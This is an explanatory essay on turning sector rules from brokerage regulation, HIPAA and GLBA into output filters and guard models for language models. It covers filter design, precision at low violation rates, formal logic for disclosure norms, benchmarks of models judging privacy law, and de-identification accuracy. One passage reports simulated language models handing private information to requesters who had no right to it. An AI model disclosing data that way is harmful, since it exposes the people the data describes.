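# Can sector regulations be translated into output filters for language models?

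## What an output filter checks and what a regulation requires

An output filter, also called a guardrail, is software that checks a language model's text before it reaches the user, then passes it, blocks it, edits it or refers it to a person. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes each reply afresh, so a company cannot approve replies in advance as it would a brochure. The law of the company's sector still applies to those replies. Hospitals, brokerages and law firms that use these models therefore often write a content policy, which lists what a reply must always or never contain, and use a filter to enforce it.

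Firms have practical reasons to like output filters. A filter works on text, so a firm can attach one to a model it did not build and cannot retrain. The simpler kinds are fast and cost little. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the manual for a filtering service from Amazon's cloud business, lists charges only for the checks a customer has switched on. A firm can also run a filter over thousands of sample texts before launch and count the mistakes. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a detect mode for this purpose, in which the filter returns what it found without acting on it. The firm can log those findings and show the log to an auditor.

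AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* suggests, among other uses, a banking application that blocks "illegal investment advice". Whether advice is illegal depends on who gives it, to whom and on what basis, and little of that appears in the words. The cases that follow, from health care, finance and law, all involve this difficulty. Which legal duties can software check from the text alone, and which depend on surrounding facts, on a procedure or on a person accountable for the act? Does a clean result from the filter create false assurance, meaning more confidence in compliance than the result justifies?

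### How a filter works

Before a filter can enforce a rule, someone has to turn the rule into a policy that software can apply. That policy may have to be short. In AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content*, a bank that wants its assistant to avoid investment advice gives the topic a name, a definition of at most 200 characters and, optionally, up to five sample phrases such as "Should I invest in gold?" AWS tells customers not to write exceptions into the definition. Other products accept longer policies, and some vendors supply ready-made ones. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers a set of rules for protecting teenagers, already worded as instructions to a model.

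A classifier reads the reply, often together with the user's prompt, because a reply like "Yes, go ahead" can't be judged without the question. The simplest classifier is a list of banned words. A pattern matcher catches strings in a given format, such as nine digits grouped like a US Social Security number. A trained classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that this type of classifier is never given the written policy and has to infer it from the labels.

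A guard model is a language model that developers have trained or prompted to label text as allowed or forbidden under a written policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy and the text together and returns a verdict with its reasoning, so a firm can change the rules by editing a document. Another guard model, DynaGuard-8B, receives numbered rules and a transcript and answers PASS or FAIL, according to the prompt reprinted in *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for guard models. *LPG* (2026) notes that a guard model that works this way must find the relevant clauses in a policy that may be long and base its verdict on them. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its policy-reading models, which are also slow and expensive to run. In some of its own launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computing. One remedy is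 to have a small, fast classifier select the texts that need closer review and send only those to the larger model.

How well an output filter can enforce a rule depends partly on the rule. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) defines a policy as a set of forbidden texts and a guard as a program that takes a prompt and a reply and returns "block" or "pass". A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden text, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. The paper proves that, for a model able to produce any finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if an algorithm can decide, for every text, whether the policy forbids it. A list of banned phrases meets that condition, but idealised policies that depend on whether a text is true, or on what it does when a computer runs it, do not.

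The theorem does not show that filters fail in ordinary use, because it sets no minimum for the average error, and exact guards exist in principle once replies have a maximum length. Amer and colleagues conclude from it that a rule defined by meaning or effect is better written as a tolerated error rate, under a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary. Sector rules on content rarely take this form. For example, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes conduct rules for US brokerage firms, bans misleading statements outright in its rule *2210. Communications with the Public* and sets no tolerated error rate.

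Many classifiers return a degree of confidence, and the firm chooses the threshold at which the filter acts. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a simple example for categories such as hate, violence and misconduct. The classifier rates its confidence that a text belongs to a category as none, low, medium or high. At low filter strength, the service blocks only high-confidence cases. Medium strength also blocks medium-confidence cases, and high strength blocks low-confidence cases as well.

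Designers choose what a filter does after it flags text. The Amazon service checks the prompt before it checks the reply. If the prompt breaks a rule, the user gets a fixed message. If the reply does, the service either replaces it with a fixed message or masks the sensitive parts with tags such as {NAME}. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a filter for the prompts that programmers send to coding assistants, has a "review" verdict as well as "allow" and "block". It also blocks on any error, including a ten-second timeout or a malformed answer, on the reasoning that a leak is irreversible and a false alarm only annoys a developer. A false alarm might matter more to a patient waiting to hear whether two drugs interact. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) proposes adding a warning to a risky prompt and letting the model answer. In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, Gehrmann,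 Huang and colleagues (2025) envisage a filter that sends flagged text to a person, who can escalate the case, cut off a malicious user or label the text to improve the filter.

### Forbidden text and required text

A filter can check for words that should not appear or for words that should. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) does both in the last check before a reply reaches the user, using a blocklist of prohibited content and an allowlist that describes a proper reply. Laws also both forbid and require text, for example by banning promises of investment returns and requiring a statement of a fund's charges.

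To enforce a rule that requires certain text, a classifier has to recognise both that the reply is of the kind that triggers the requirement and that the required words are missing. *CourtGuard* (2026) includes a guard policy that works this way. The policy treats medical advice as a violation when the reply neither states uncertainty nor suggests consulting a professional, and investment recommendations as a violation when they come without a disclaimer or an acknowledgement of risk. Software can easily repair such breaches by appending a standard sentence, but that sentence may not satisfy the law. Gehrmann and colleagues note that a widely used general-purpose safety benchmark accepts specialised advice as long as it comes with a disclaimer, and they doubt that this fits the rules for businesses that give financial advice.

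Requirements are harder to check when they don't specify what a communication must say. FINRA forbids firms from omitting a material fact if the omission would make a communication misleading in context. A filter can search for a known disclaimer, but it cannot identify which facts the model left out from the reply alone.

### Five kinds of duty

To compare laws as different as health privacy and consumer credit, it helps to sort duties by what someone would need to see in order to detect a breach:

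- An **output duty** is one whose breach shows in the text itself.
- A **context duty** is one whose breach depends on facts outside the text, such as who receives it, for what purpose and in which jurisdiction.
- A **process duty** concerns how people or systems produced, approved, recorded or reviewed the text or decision.
- An **accountability duty** requires that some licensed, registered or supervising person or firm answer for the act.
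- An **aggregate duty** concerns the pattern across many outputs, so that no single output can settle whether anyone has broken it.

This is a working classification for the cases here. No statute or regulator uses it, and one legal provision often falls under several headings. Rhodes and Singer (2026) draw a similar line in *BMMS*, a method for measuring models against rulebooks, by keeping only obligations that an assistant could meet or break in a single response or action. They also give an example of a duty that can be mistaken for an output rule. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider to design the system so that people learn they are dealing with AI, although telling them so is an utterance. Gehrmann and colleagues' list of content risks for finance covers only what is apparent from the content. They acknowledge that it misses aggregate effects, since the market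 could become unstable if many firms rely on one model that slightly favors certain securities, even if no individual reply is objectionable.

### One sentence from a brokerage chatbot

Suppose a brokerage's chatbot writes to a customer: "This fund returned 9% a year and suits you."

The words "returned 9% a year" trigger rules about what the message says. FINRA's rule forbids firms from implying that past performance will recur and requires balanced treatment of risks and benefits, but the sentence mentions no risk. If the fund is an ordinary mutual fund, the message must also give standardised performance figures, the maximum sales charge if there is one, and the fund's yearly operating expenses. A filter can detect that all of this is missing, but it needs the fund's records to check whether 9% is correct.

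Even the output duties have details that a short policy omits. The ban on predicting performance has exceptions, such as price targets in research reports that meet certain conditions, but an AWS topic definition has no place to list exceptions. The rule will also change on February 1, 2027, when an amendment listed in FINRA's *Notices* will allow specified projections and targeted returns. After that date, a filter built on the older text would block some lawful sentences until somebody updated its policy.

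Telling a customer that an investment "suits you" raises a context duty. *Regulation best interest*, a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (the federal securities regulator) published in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), applies to brokers who recommend securities to retail customers. A broker must have a reasonable basis to believe that the recommendation is in the customer's best interest, given an investment profile that includes age, other holdings, tax status, time horizon, need for ready cash and tolerance for risk. The words "suits you" may therefore be lawful when addressed to a salaried 35-year-old but a violation when addressed to a retiree who needs the money next spring. A firm could give the filter the customer's file, but the filter would then have to assess the investment as well as the text, and its accuracy would depend on the file. The rule also imposes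 an aggregate duty, since a series of recommended transactions must not be excessive when taken together, even if each looks sound in isolation. The customer may receive the required disclosures before the recommendation, so their absence from the chatbot's reply does not prove a violation.

Approval and record-keeping are process duties, and the number of recipients matters for them. A written message to 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days is "correspondence", which the firm must supervise and review. If the same message goes to a twenty-sixth investor in that period, it becomes a "retail communication". Because this one recommends a product, a registered principal (a supervisor with the appropriate qualification) must then approve it before use. The firm must keep a copy with the dates of use and the approver's name. A filter's log may help with the archive, but a "pass" entry does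 not count as a principal's approval. In *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), FINRA acknowledges that prior approval fits AI-written messages badly and proposes to let firms decide, based on risk, which ones need it.

The accountability duty applies to whoever is behind the chatbot. The best-interest rule binds a broker, a dealer or a person associated with one, and FINRA holds its member firms responsible for their communications whether a human or a machine wrote them. If an unregistered software company showed a customer the same text as a broker, with every disclosure in place, an output filter would give the same result. But Gehrmann and colleagues warn that a technology vendor that acts like a regulated financial firm may itself become subject to direct regulation.

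### Measuring a filter

Four metrics measure how well a filter performs on the duties it can check. Recall is the share of real violations it catches. Precision is the share of its flags that are real violations. The false positive rate is the share of lawful texts it flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

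Precision depends on how common violations are, and this makes test results easy to misread. Let π be the share of all texts that violate the policy, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Correct flags then make up a share πr of all texts and false alarms a share (1−π)f, so that

precision = πr / (πr + (1−π)f)

Gehrmann and colleagues give the example of a filter with perfect recall and a 1% false positive rate, where 0.01% of real queries are malicious. If the same rates apply to a million replies, the filter catches all 100 that break the policy but also blocks 9,999 of the 999,900 lawful ones. Its precision is therefore about 1%, and if human reviewers check the blocked replies, they read about 100 lawful ones for each violation. To make even half the flags correct, the firm would have to reduce the false positive rate to about 0.01%.

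The same filter would score much higher on a test set where unsafe replies are common. Gehrmann and colleagues collected 7,340 replies by having people attack financial question-answering systems, and 772 of them (10.5%) were unsafe. At that rate, a filter with perfect recall and a 1% false positive rate has a precision of 92% and an F1 of 0.96, compared with an F1 of 0.02 in the million-reply example.

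Adjusting a filter to catch more unsafe replies can also make it wrongly flag more ordinary queries. When Gehrmann and colleagues rewrote the prompt of ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, to cover financial risks, its recall on unsafe replies rose from 2% to 25%, but the share of ordinary business queries it wrongly flagged rose from zero to 32.8%.

All four numbers also depend on how someone labels each test text, as a violation or not. A labeller who sees only "This fund returned 9% a year and suits you" can tell that the charges are missing but not whether the fund suits the customer. A filter can therefore reach perfect recall on such a test even if the firm keeps recommending unsuitable funds.

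## HIPAA's disclosure rules written as logic

In 2010, a group at Carnegie Mellon University translated parts of two US privacy laws into formal logic, a notation in which a program can work out whether a conclusion follows from recorded facts. In *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws*, DeYoung, Garg and colleagues present what they believe is the first complete formal version of the two laws' provisions on sending information. The formal version runs to about 120 pages, including the legal text and explanations.

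One of the laws is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Its Privacy Rule limits what hospitals, doctors, health insurers and other "covered entities" may do with protected health information (PHI), meaning identifiable health information that they or their contractors hold. The other law is the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA), which protects the nonpublic personal information of people who deal with banks and other financial institutions.

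The group left out sections that make abstract demands, such as GLBA's call for standards to "ensure the security and confidentiality of customer records". A program that checks individual messages can't check this, because it is a duty about an institution's processes. The group's estimates of how much software could enforce therefore apply only to the part of each law that suits software best.

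### Who sends what to whom, and on what terms

The formulas build on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. The theory defines privacy as information moving in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from, rather than as secrecy. To judge a movement of information, one needs to know the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information moves, such as the subject's consent, a duty of confidentiality or a particular purpose.

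The theory concerns social norms, and a lawful disclosure can still violate them. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) makes this point and calls putting the theory into practice a significant challenge. DeYoung and colleagues took on the narrower task of using the theory's structure to represent only what the two statutes require.

They divided the statutes' clauses into two groups. A permitting norm describes a condition under which an organisation may send information. For example, a covered entity may disclose PHI for a health care provider's treatment activities. A denying norm describes a condition without which an organisation may not send it. With a few exceptions, for example, a covered entity may not disclose psychotherapy notes unless the patient has authorised it. If P₁ to Pₘ are the permitting norms and N₁ to Nₙ the denying norms,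 then

lawful = (P₁ or P₂ or … or Pₘ) and (N₁ and N₂ and … and Nₙ)

A message is lawful only if it satisfies at least one permitting norm and every denying norm. It satisfies a denying norm if it meets the norm's condition or falls outside the norm's scope, so the rule on psychotherapy notes does not stop a hospital from sending an X-ray. The program repeats the test for each piece of information about each person in the message.

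An exception to a denying norm offers another way to satisfy it. For example, the therapist who wrote the notes may use them for treatment without an authorisation. An exception to a permitting norm instead adds a condition. A hospital may report domestic violence, for example, but it must tell the victim about the report.

DeYoung and colleagues counted 84 clauses in their version of HIPAA: 58 permitting norms, seven denying norms and 19 exceptions. Their version of GLBA has 15: five denying norms and ten exceptions. HIPAA forbids disclosures by default and GLBA allows them, so a program that cannot match a message to any clause should block it under HIPAA and pass it under GLBA.

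The translation also exposed what the group regards as a loophole in GLBA. An outside company that receives customer data from a bank may pass it to another outside company only if the bank could lawfully have sent it there directly. But the clause binds only companies that received the data from a financial institution. It doesn't limit where the second company sends the data, and a filter that followed the text exactly would have the same gap.

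### One blood test and three recipients

Suppose a hospital's AI assistant drafts the sentence "Ana Ruiz's blood test shows that she has diabetes." The norm that permits disclosure for treatment applies only when the sender is acting as a covered entity, the recipient is acting as a health care provider for Ana, the information is protected health information (PHI), and the purpose is treatment by that provider.

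If the hospital sends the sentence to the doctor who treats Ana's diabetes, all four conditions hold. No denying norm prohibits the disclosure, and the hospital does not need Ana's consent.

If the hospital sends it to Ana's employer, the conditions on recipient and purpose both fail. Because HIPAA forbids any disclosure it does not permit, this one is unlawful unless another clause permits it, for example because Ana signed an authorisation.

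The hospital may also send the sentence to Ana herself. If she has asked for her records, it must respond within a fixed period, typically 30 days, though it may refuse if access would endanger her or someone else. The hospital could therefore break the law by sending nothing, and an output filter cannot detect this because it only checks messages that have been written.

The sentence is the same in all three cases, so a filter that receives only the sentence must either pass it every time or block it every time. Passing it allows the disclosure to the employer, while blocking it prevents Ana's doctor from receiving a diagnosis.

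Adding the recipient's name would not fully solve the problem. DeYoung and colleagues distinguish the roles a person holds from the role they are acting in. If Ana's doctor also advises her employer on hiring and asks for the result in that role, the treatment norm no longer applies, even though the name on the message is the same.

### How much of the two laws software could enforce

DeYoung and colleagues estimated how much human checking each clause would need every time an organisation disclosed something. Their estimates, which they call preliminary, give the following totals:

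| Human checking per disclosure | HIPAA clauses (of 84) | GLBA clauses (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 8 |
| Little or none, by a trained non-expert | 47 | 12 |
| Substantial, by a medical or legal expert | 37 | 3 |

The second row includes the clauses in the first. By this estimate, software could enforce about a fifth of the HIPAA clauses unaided and more than half with modest help. These figures count clauses rather than disclosures, and a hospital might rely on the treatment clause thousands of times a day and on the clause about suspicious deaths a few times a year.

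The totals also depend on much more than reading messages. One technique is to standardise documents. GLBA requires banks to send customers a yearly privacy notice, and a program can't easily check whether an arbitrary letter meets that requirement. But a bank's lawyers can write and approve one notice, and the program then only has to confirm that each customer received it. Another technique is to design the organisation so that certain breaches cannot happen. HIPAA lets hospitals disclose directory information for directory purposes. If the information desk has access only to the directory and answers only directory requests, its disclosures meet the purpose condition without anyone inspecting them.

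Access control, the rules that decide which employees can open which records, also helps enforce HIPAA's disclosure rules. DeYoung and colleagues propose that when the system cannot establish a fact, it should assume that the disclosure is lawful and leave the question to a later audit. Otherwise, a hospital might delay emergency care while someone confirms a doctor's reason for opening a file. PolicyGuard, the filter for coding assistants, instead blocks on any error. An audit can find an unlawful disclosure and lead to discipline or a change in procedure, but it cannot retrieve the information.

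### The facts that a program could not establish

All but one of the 99 clauses (the exception is in GLBA) depend on a test that the group calls "contains", which checks whether a message includes a given type of information about a given person. The group could not define this test for free text because classifying raw messages was too complex, so they left it to people.

Purpose causes difficulty in virtually all the HIPAA clauses. The logic can represent that administering a blood test is a kind of treatment, but someone still has to establish why a particular person sent a particular message. The law is also unclear about how long a purpose lasts. When a hospital gives information to a health authority to control a disease, HIPAA does not specify whether the authority must use it only for that purpose. DeYoung and colleagues point out that the stricter reading could harm patients. If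 a doctor sent blood to a laboratory and forgot to list billing as a purpose, the laboratory could not bill the patient and might not complete the analysis.

Some clauses depend on what someone believes. A hospital may tell the police that a patient has died if it suspects a crime was the cause. Without that condition, the clause would let hospitals send the police the health information of anyone who had died. The formula therefore includes the belief as a condition, but a person has to say whether the hospital holds it.

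Other clauses depend on events that have not yet happened. A hospital must normally give patients a chance to keep their names out of its directory. If a patient arrives in a coma, the hospital may list the patient anyway but must offer the choice once that becomes practicable. No one can know on the day of the listing whether the hospital will meet that obligation, and the law sets no deadline for it.

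### Checking the log and handing over the rest

A year later, three members of the group published *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011), which presents a procedure for auditing an organisation's records when some of these facts are missing. The procedure, called *reduce*, takes a log and a policy and returns a residual policy containing only the parts that cannot be decided from the log.

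The procedure uses the log to mark each basic statement in the policy as true, false or unknown. It then simplifies the formula by removing the true and false statements, which leaves a residual policy containing only the unknown ones. When the log grows, the organisation can run the procedure again on the residual policy.

Rules about "all messages" are difficult to check because the number of possible messages is infinite, and a program that tried them all would never stop. Garg and colleagues restrict how such rules may be written so that the program can find the finite set of relevant messages by searching the log. They prove that each run finishes, that the residual policy is equivalent to the original on every later version of the log, and that the residual policy keeps only statements whose truth cannot be determined from the log.

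They illustrate the procedure with a policy modelled on patients' right to their records. When someone requests her information, an administrator in the records department must reply as soon as feasible and within 30 days. Suppose the log has entries for days 1, 3 and 7, and Alice asked for her medical record on day 3. After the first run, the remaining policy requires that someone in the records department send Alice her record by day 33 and that an earlier reply not have been feasible. The general policy also still applies to any other requests.

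The log shows that Bob, who works in the records department, sent Alice a message on day 11. A second run confirms Bob's role, the recipient and the date, but a human auditor still has to decide whether the message contained Alice's medical record and whether the department could feasibly have replied on day 3 or day 7. If Bob sent the wrong document, a correct reply before day 33 could still meet the deadline.

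This result is more useful to an auditor than a filter's "pass" because it lists the questions that remain open. But *reduce* runs after the event. Garg and colleagues note that it could work as a live monitor only for policies without subjective conditions or future obligations, and only if it had all the relevant past logs. Subjective conditions appear throughout most of HIPAA.

Garg and colleagues estimated that the procedure could automatically settle every basic statement in 17 of the 84 HIPAA clauses, and at least 80% of the statements in 24 others. A person would still have to settle the remaining statements in those 24 clauses, and the case may depend on one of them.

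The procedure also depends on the quality of the log. In another example, the sender attaches machine-readable tags to each message, naming the people it concerns, the types of information it contains and its purpose. A program can read the tags easily, but Garg and colleagues acknowledge that a tag may not match the content. Language models can help by reading the message itself.

### Language models as judges of HIPAA cases

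A language model can read "Ana's sugar is still far too high, so I've doubled her metformin" and recognise health information about Ana, although the sentence names no disease. In 2010, a person had to do this. Models may have removed the main obstacle to automating HIPAA, and researchers have since tested them on the whole legal judgment.

*PrivaCI-Bench* (Li, Hu et al., 2025) tested whether six models could tell from a case description if a given law permitted the conduct, prohibited it or did not apply. The HIPAA portion consists of 214 court cases. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, scored highest on these, with 89.25% accuracy when asked directly. Smaller models scored between 46% and 81%.

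The wording of the instructions changed the scores considerably. Asking for a step-by-step plan first raised the accuracy of QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, from 70% to 88%, but lowered GPT-4o-mini's from 81% to 68% and DeepSeek-R1's to 82%. Retrieving relevant sections of HIPAA raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy to 88%, but retrieval reduced accuracy on European privacy law.

These figures do not measure how well a model would catch unlawful disclosures. Of the 211 HIPAA cases whose labels Li and colleagues list, HIPAA permitted the conduct in 86, did not apply in 106 and prohibited the conduct in only 19. A program that sorted the other cases perfectly but never identified a violation would score 91%, higher than DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 made 23 errors, so judging by accuracy alone, it could have missed every violation. A filter's operator would want to know the recall on those 19 cases,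 though with so few cases it would be only a rough guide. Newer models may score higher, but the test would still have the same weakness.

The portion on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, is much larger, but all 2,462 of its prohibited examples come from real cases, while the 675 permitted ones come from companies' privacy policies and invented scenarios. A model might therefore do well partly by distinguishing accounts of legal cases from privacy policies. GPT-4o-mini was right 92% of the time, compared with 78% for a program that always answered "prohibited".

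Training on such cases can make a small model competitive with a large one. In *Context Reasoner*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) first trained OpenThinker-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, on 5,080 worked answers from DeepSeek-R1. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. The trained model scored 92.19% on GDPR cases and 88.37% on HIPAA cases, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 on both.

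The abstract reports a gain of 17.64 percentage points across the three laws tested, measured against an older model, Qwen2.5-7B. The gain over OpenThinker-7B itself is 8.58 points. The evidence on HIPAA is thin. Hu and colleagues held back a fifth of the cases for testing, and their percentages match a test set of 43 HIPAA cases, of which the trained model got 38 right and OpenThinker-7B got 35. If the split preserved the proportions of the full set, about four of the 43 involved a violation. The reward depended only on the verdict, so training did not penalize faulty legal reasoning that led to a correct answer.

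An auditor would also want the reasoning behind a verdict. In *Scaling Policy Compliance Assessment in Language Models with Policy Reasoning Traces*, Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi (2025) gave models worked chains of reasoning that connect a case to a policy's clauses, either in the prompt or during training. The method produced the best results at the time on HIPAA and GDPR. It also made models better at citing the right clause, which helps a reviewer check the verdict against the law.

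Good results on described cases may not carry over to the short texts that filters usually handle. In *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) tested six openly available models on 225 requests to a company's AI system. The rules were nine company policies unrelated to HIPAA, such as a ban on asking for session cookies. A model had to recognise that a request broke a rule and name the rule. Each model's best accuracy across thirteen ways of prompting was between 33% and 55%.

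About 53% of the requests broke no rule, so a program that approved everything would have come close to the top score. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, scored 53.33% by approving almost everything, identifying two violations and missing 99. Most of the models were small and only one was a reasoning model, so the results are weak evidence about the best systems available now.

### Facts that the text leaves out

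Models can now do much of the "contains" test automatically, though they still make mistakes. Li and colleagues also asked multiple-choice questions about who sent what to whom in each case. On the HIPAA cases, five models averaged 92% when the wrong answers were obviously different from the right one and 67% when they were close in meaning. The treatment norm can depend on a close distinction like the one between a patient's doctor and another doctor at the same hospital.

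The accounts in the benchmarks include facts that may be missing from the text a filter checks. A court case describes a dispute after lawyers have argued over who asked for the records, why, and with whose permission. The sentence about Ana's diabetes includes none of that. A model that is right about nine court cases in ten can often apply HIPAA to stated facts, but a hospital still has to obtain those facts.

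Li and colleagues found that accuracy on the HIPAA cases rose markedly when they added labels giving the sender, recipient, subject, type of information, purpose and consent, and rose again when they added the relevant clauses. GPT-4o had extracted those labels from the same case descriptions, with people checking some of the results, so the labels mostly organised facts that the models already had. The experiment shows that models can overlook facts in a case description, but it does not measure how they perform when purpose or consent is missing.

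*Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) comes closer to the blood-test example. It includes 1,500 test items that change one fact at a time. In one, a coworker knows that Jordan has a chronic illness, and someone asks about it. The person asking is a specialist, relative, employer, stranger or journalist, while the rest of the text stays the same. Even here, the item states that Jordan gave permission, a fact that a deployed filter would have to get from a consent record.

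Several recent designs supply such facts separately. In *Privacy Conductor* (2026), a model that judges disclosures under HIPAA receives fields for the sender, recipient, subject, type of information, purpose and consent, along with an account of the case. The model is instructed not to assume unstated facts. If the record shows no consent, the field reads "none stated". The verdict therefore depends on how complete and accurate the record is. If Ana signed a paper authorisation that nobody entered into the system, the model might correctly apply HIPAA to the fields and still block a lawful message to her employer.

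*Judging Before Propagation* (2026) describes a similar judge for systems in which several AI agents exchange information. The system supplies the transmission principle for each connection between agents as a trusted input, so the judge does not have to infer it from the message. The judge also takes into account the information the recipient already has. A harmless detail can reveal something private when combined with earlier ones, and a filter that checks each message in isolation would miss this.

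ARIEL, the system in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2025), divides the task much as the Carnegie Mellon group did when it left "contains" to people and the rest to logic. A language model places a data-sharing request in a hierarchy of categories, and a rule-based program then determines whether the user's data may go to the person or company asking. A reviewer can therefore see whether an error came from the classification or from a rule.

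A system can sometimes infer purpose from behaviour. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) examines whether agents, which can use other software as well as write text, follow GDPR principles. If a customer agreed to the use of her data for support and the agent then calls a marketing tool, that call is evidence of a different purpose, whatever the agent writes. The monitor has to follow the whole sequence of events, since several of the principles depend on earlier steps, and it needs a record of the purpose the customer originally agreed to. The evidence of purpose therefore comes from logs and permissions, not from the wording of a reply.

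The person asking may also state a purpose in the conversation, but anyone can type "I'm her cardiologist and I need this for treatment." *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) simulated conversations in which one language model held private information and another tried to obtain it. The models holding the information shared it with the rightful recipients when they needed it, but also disclosed it to others who had no right to it. A hospital can reduce this risk by checking the cardiologist's login and the list of doctors assigned to the patient before the model answers.

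A filter could use such records to answer many questions about recipient, purpose and consent. The clause on suspicious deaths is harder to automate because it requires that the hospital itself suspect a crime. A model might notice that a patient's notes describe unexplained bruises, but someone with authority at the hospital has to accept or reject the model's inference. A filter could also approve a directory listing for a patient in a coma, but it couldn't ensure that anyone later offers the patient a choice about the listing. The hospital needs a reminder in its own system and an employee responsible for acting on it.

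## Removing patient identifiers from model output

HIPAA limits the disclosure of health information only if it could identify someone. Once a hospital removes whatever could identify the patient, the text is no longer PHI, and the Privacy Rule lets the hospital send it to anyone for any purpose. An AI assistant that summarises cases for outside researchers would then need no check on who receives each summary or why. HIPAA offers two methods for removing identifiers, and one of them, Safe Harbor, is largely a list that a programmer could turn into a filter.

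### Eighteen identifiers and a condition about knowledge

The list is in section 164.514 of the federal health regulations, and HHS, the US Department of Health and Human Services, explains it in its guidance. An organisation must remove 18 types of identifier, including those of the patient's relatives, employers and household members:

- names, full-face photographs, and biometric identifiers such as fingerprints and voiceprints
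- places smaller than a state, and dates more specific than a year
- telephone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses and IP addresses
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers
- vehicle and device identifiers
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

Some items have exceptions. The first three digits of a ZIP code may stay if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover, and ages must be removed only if they are over 89. Suppose an assistant drafts the sentence "Ana Ruiz, 52, saw Dr. Lee in Tampa, Florida, on March 3, 2026 about her diabetes." The hospital must remove Ana's name, "Tampa" and "March 3". Her age, the state, the year and the diagnosis may stay. The doctor's name may also stay because the list does not cover health care staff.

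The last item on the list is harder to program because the software has to recognise when an ordinary description fits only one person. HHS gives the example of a record that lists a patient's occupation as the current president of a state university.

Safe Harbor also requires that the organisation have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information, alone or in combination with other information, to identify the patient. In one of HHS's examples, a patient gives birth to an unusually large number of children at once and the news media report it. If the hospital knows about the coverage, removing the listed identifiers is not enough. In another, the hospital knows that the researcher receiving the data has a relative in it and would recognise the relative's series of operations. A filter that checks only the text cannot verify this condition, because it cannot establish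 what the hospital knows about the news or the recipient.

The other method is expert determination. A person with suitable statistical knowledge must find that there is only a very small risk that the expected recipient could identify anyone, even using other information reasonably available to them, and must document the analysis. HHS does not define "very small" numerically or require the expert to have a particular academic degree. An expert might approve a filter that misses a few identifiers if the recipient is a research group that has agreed not to identify patients, but reject the same filter for a public website. Some experts approve a method only for a fixed period, because technology and available data change.

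Expert determination can allow for a known error rate, whereas Safe Harbor requires the organisation to remove every listed identifier that is recognisable as one, wherever it appears in the text.

### How redaction software finds identifiers

A redaction filter deletes identifiers or replaces them with tags. Pattern matchers work well for email addresses and most phone numbers but poorly for names, and they can't distinguish the month May from a patient named May.

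Named-entity recognition uses a model trained on labelled text to mark words as names, places, dates and so on. Because the model uses the surrounding words, it can recognise a surname that was not in its training data. A guard model can do this too, and a hospital can instruct it to keep doctors' names or remove the nicknames of local clinics.

A hospital can also search the text for details it already holds, such as the patient's name and date of birth. This is reliable for those details but cannot find anything missing from the record. In *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction*, Lehmann and Werthebach (2026) instructed a language model to write German discharge letters about invented patients, with placeholders instead of identifiers. A search for known details found problems in 23 of the 1,150 attempts, while a second language model found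 stray identifiers in 75. Only seven letters appeared in both groups. Most of the identifiers the second model found were ages and other details that the first model had made up.

### Recall and over-redaction on clinical text

Three recent studies tested these methods on medical records. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) used nursing notes from intensive care in which realistic fakes replaced the real identifiers. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) used 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Texas, in which annotators marked 5,322 identifiers. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025) used 3,650 records from hospitals in Oxford, mostly reports on scans and tissue samples.

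| Study | Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burkin | Patterns | 25.7% | 87.1% |
| | Named-entity model trained on clinical notes | 87.0% | 58.3% |
| | Guard model (Gemma 4 26B) | 95.6% | 87.6% |
| Palacios and colleagues | Patterns | 57.4% | 96.4% |
| | General named-entity model with patterns | 77.3% | 34.4% |
| | Guard model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 96.0% | 88.3% |
| Kuo and colleagues | Microsoft's Azure redaction service | 95.0% | 92.8% |
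| | Guard model (Llama-3-8B) | 99.0% | 7.7% |
| | One clinician scored against another | 98.6% | 96.7% |

The studies used different texts and scoring rules, so the table is a better guide to differences within a study than between studies. Pattern matching was precise but missed many identifiers. The general named-entity model in the Texas study labelled drugs, diagnoses and body parts as identifiers. Good language models did best overall, but the small and now dated Llama-3-8B reached 99% recall only by removing far too much, including diagnoses and symptoms. About 12 in 13 of its redactions were wrong.

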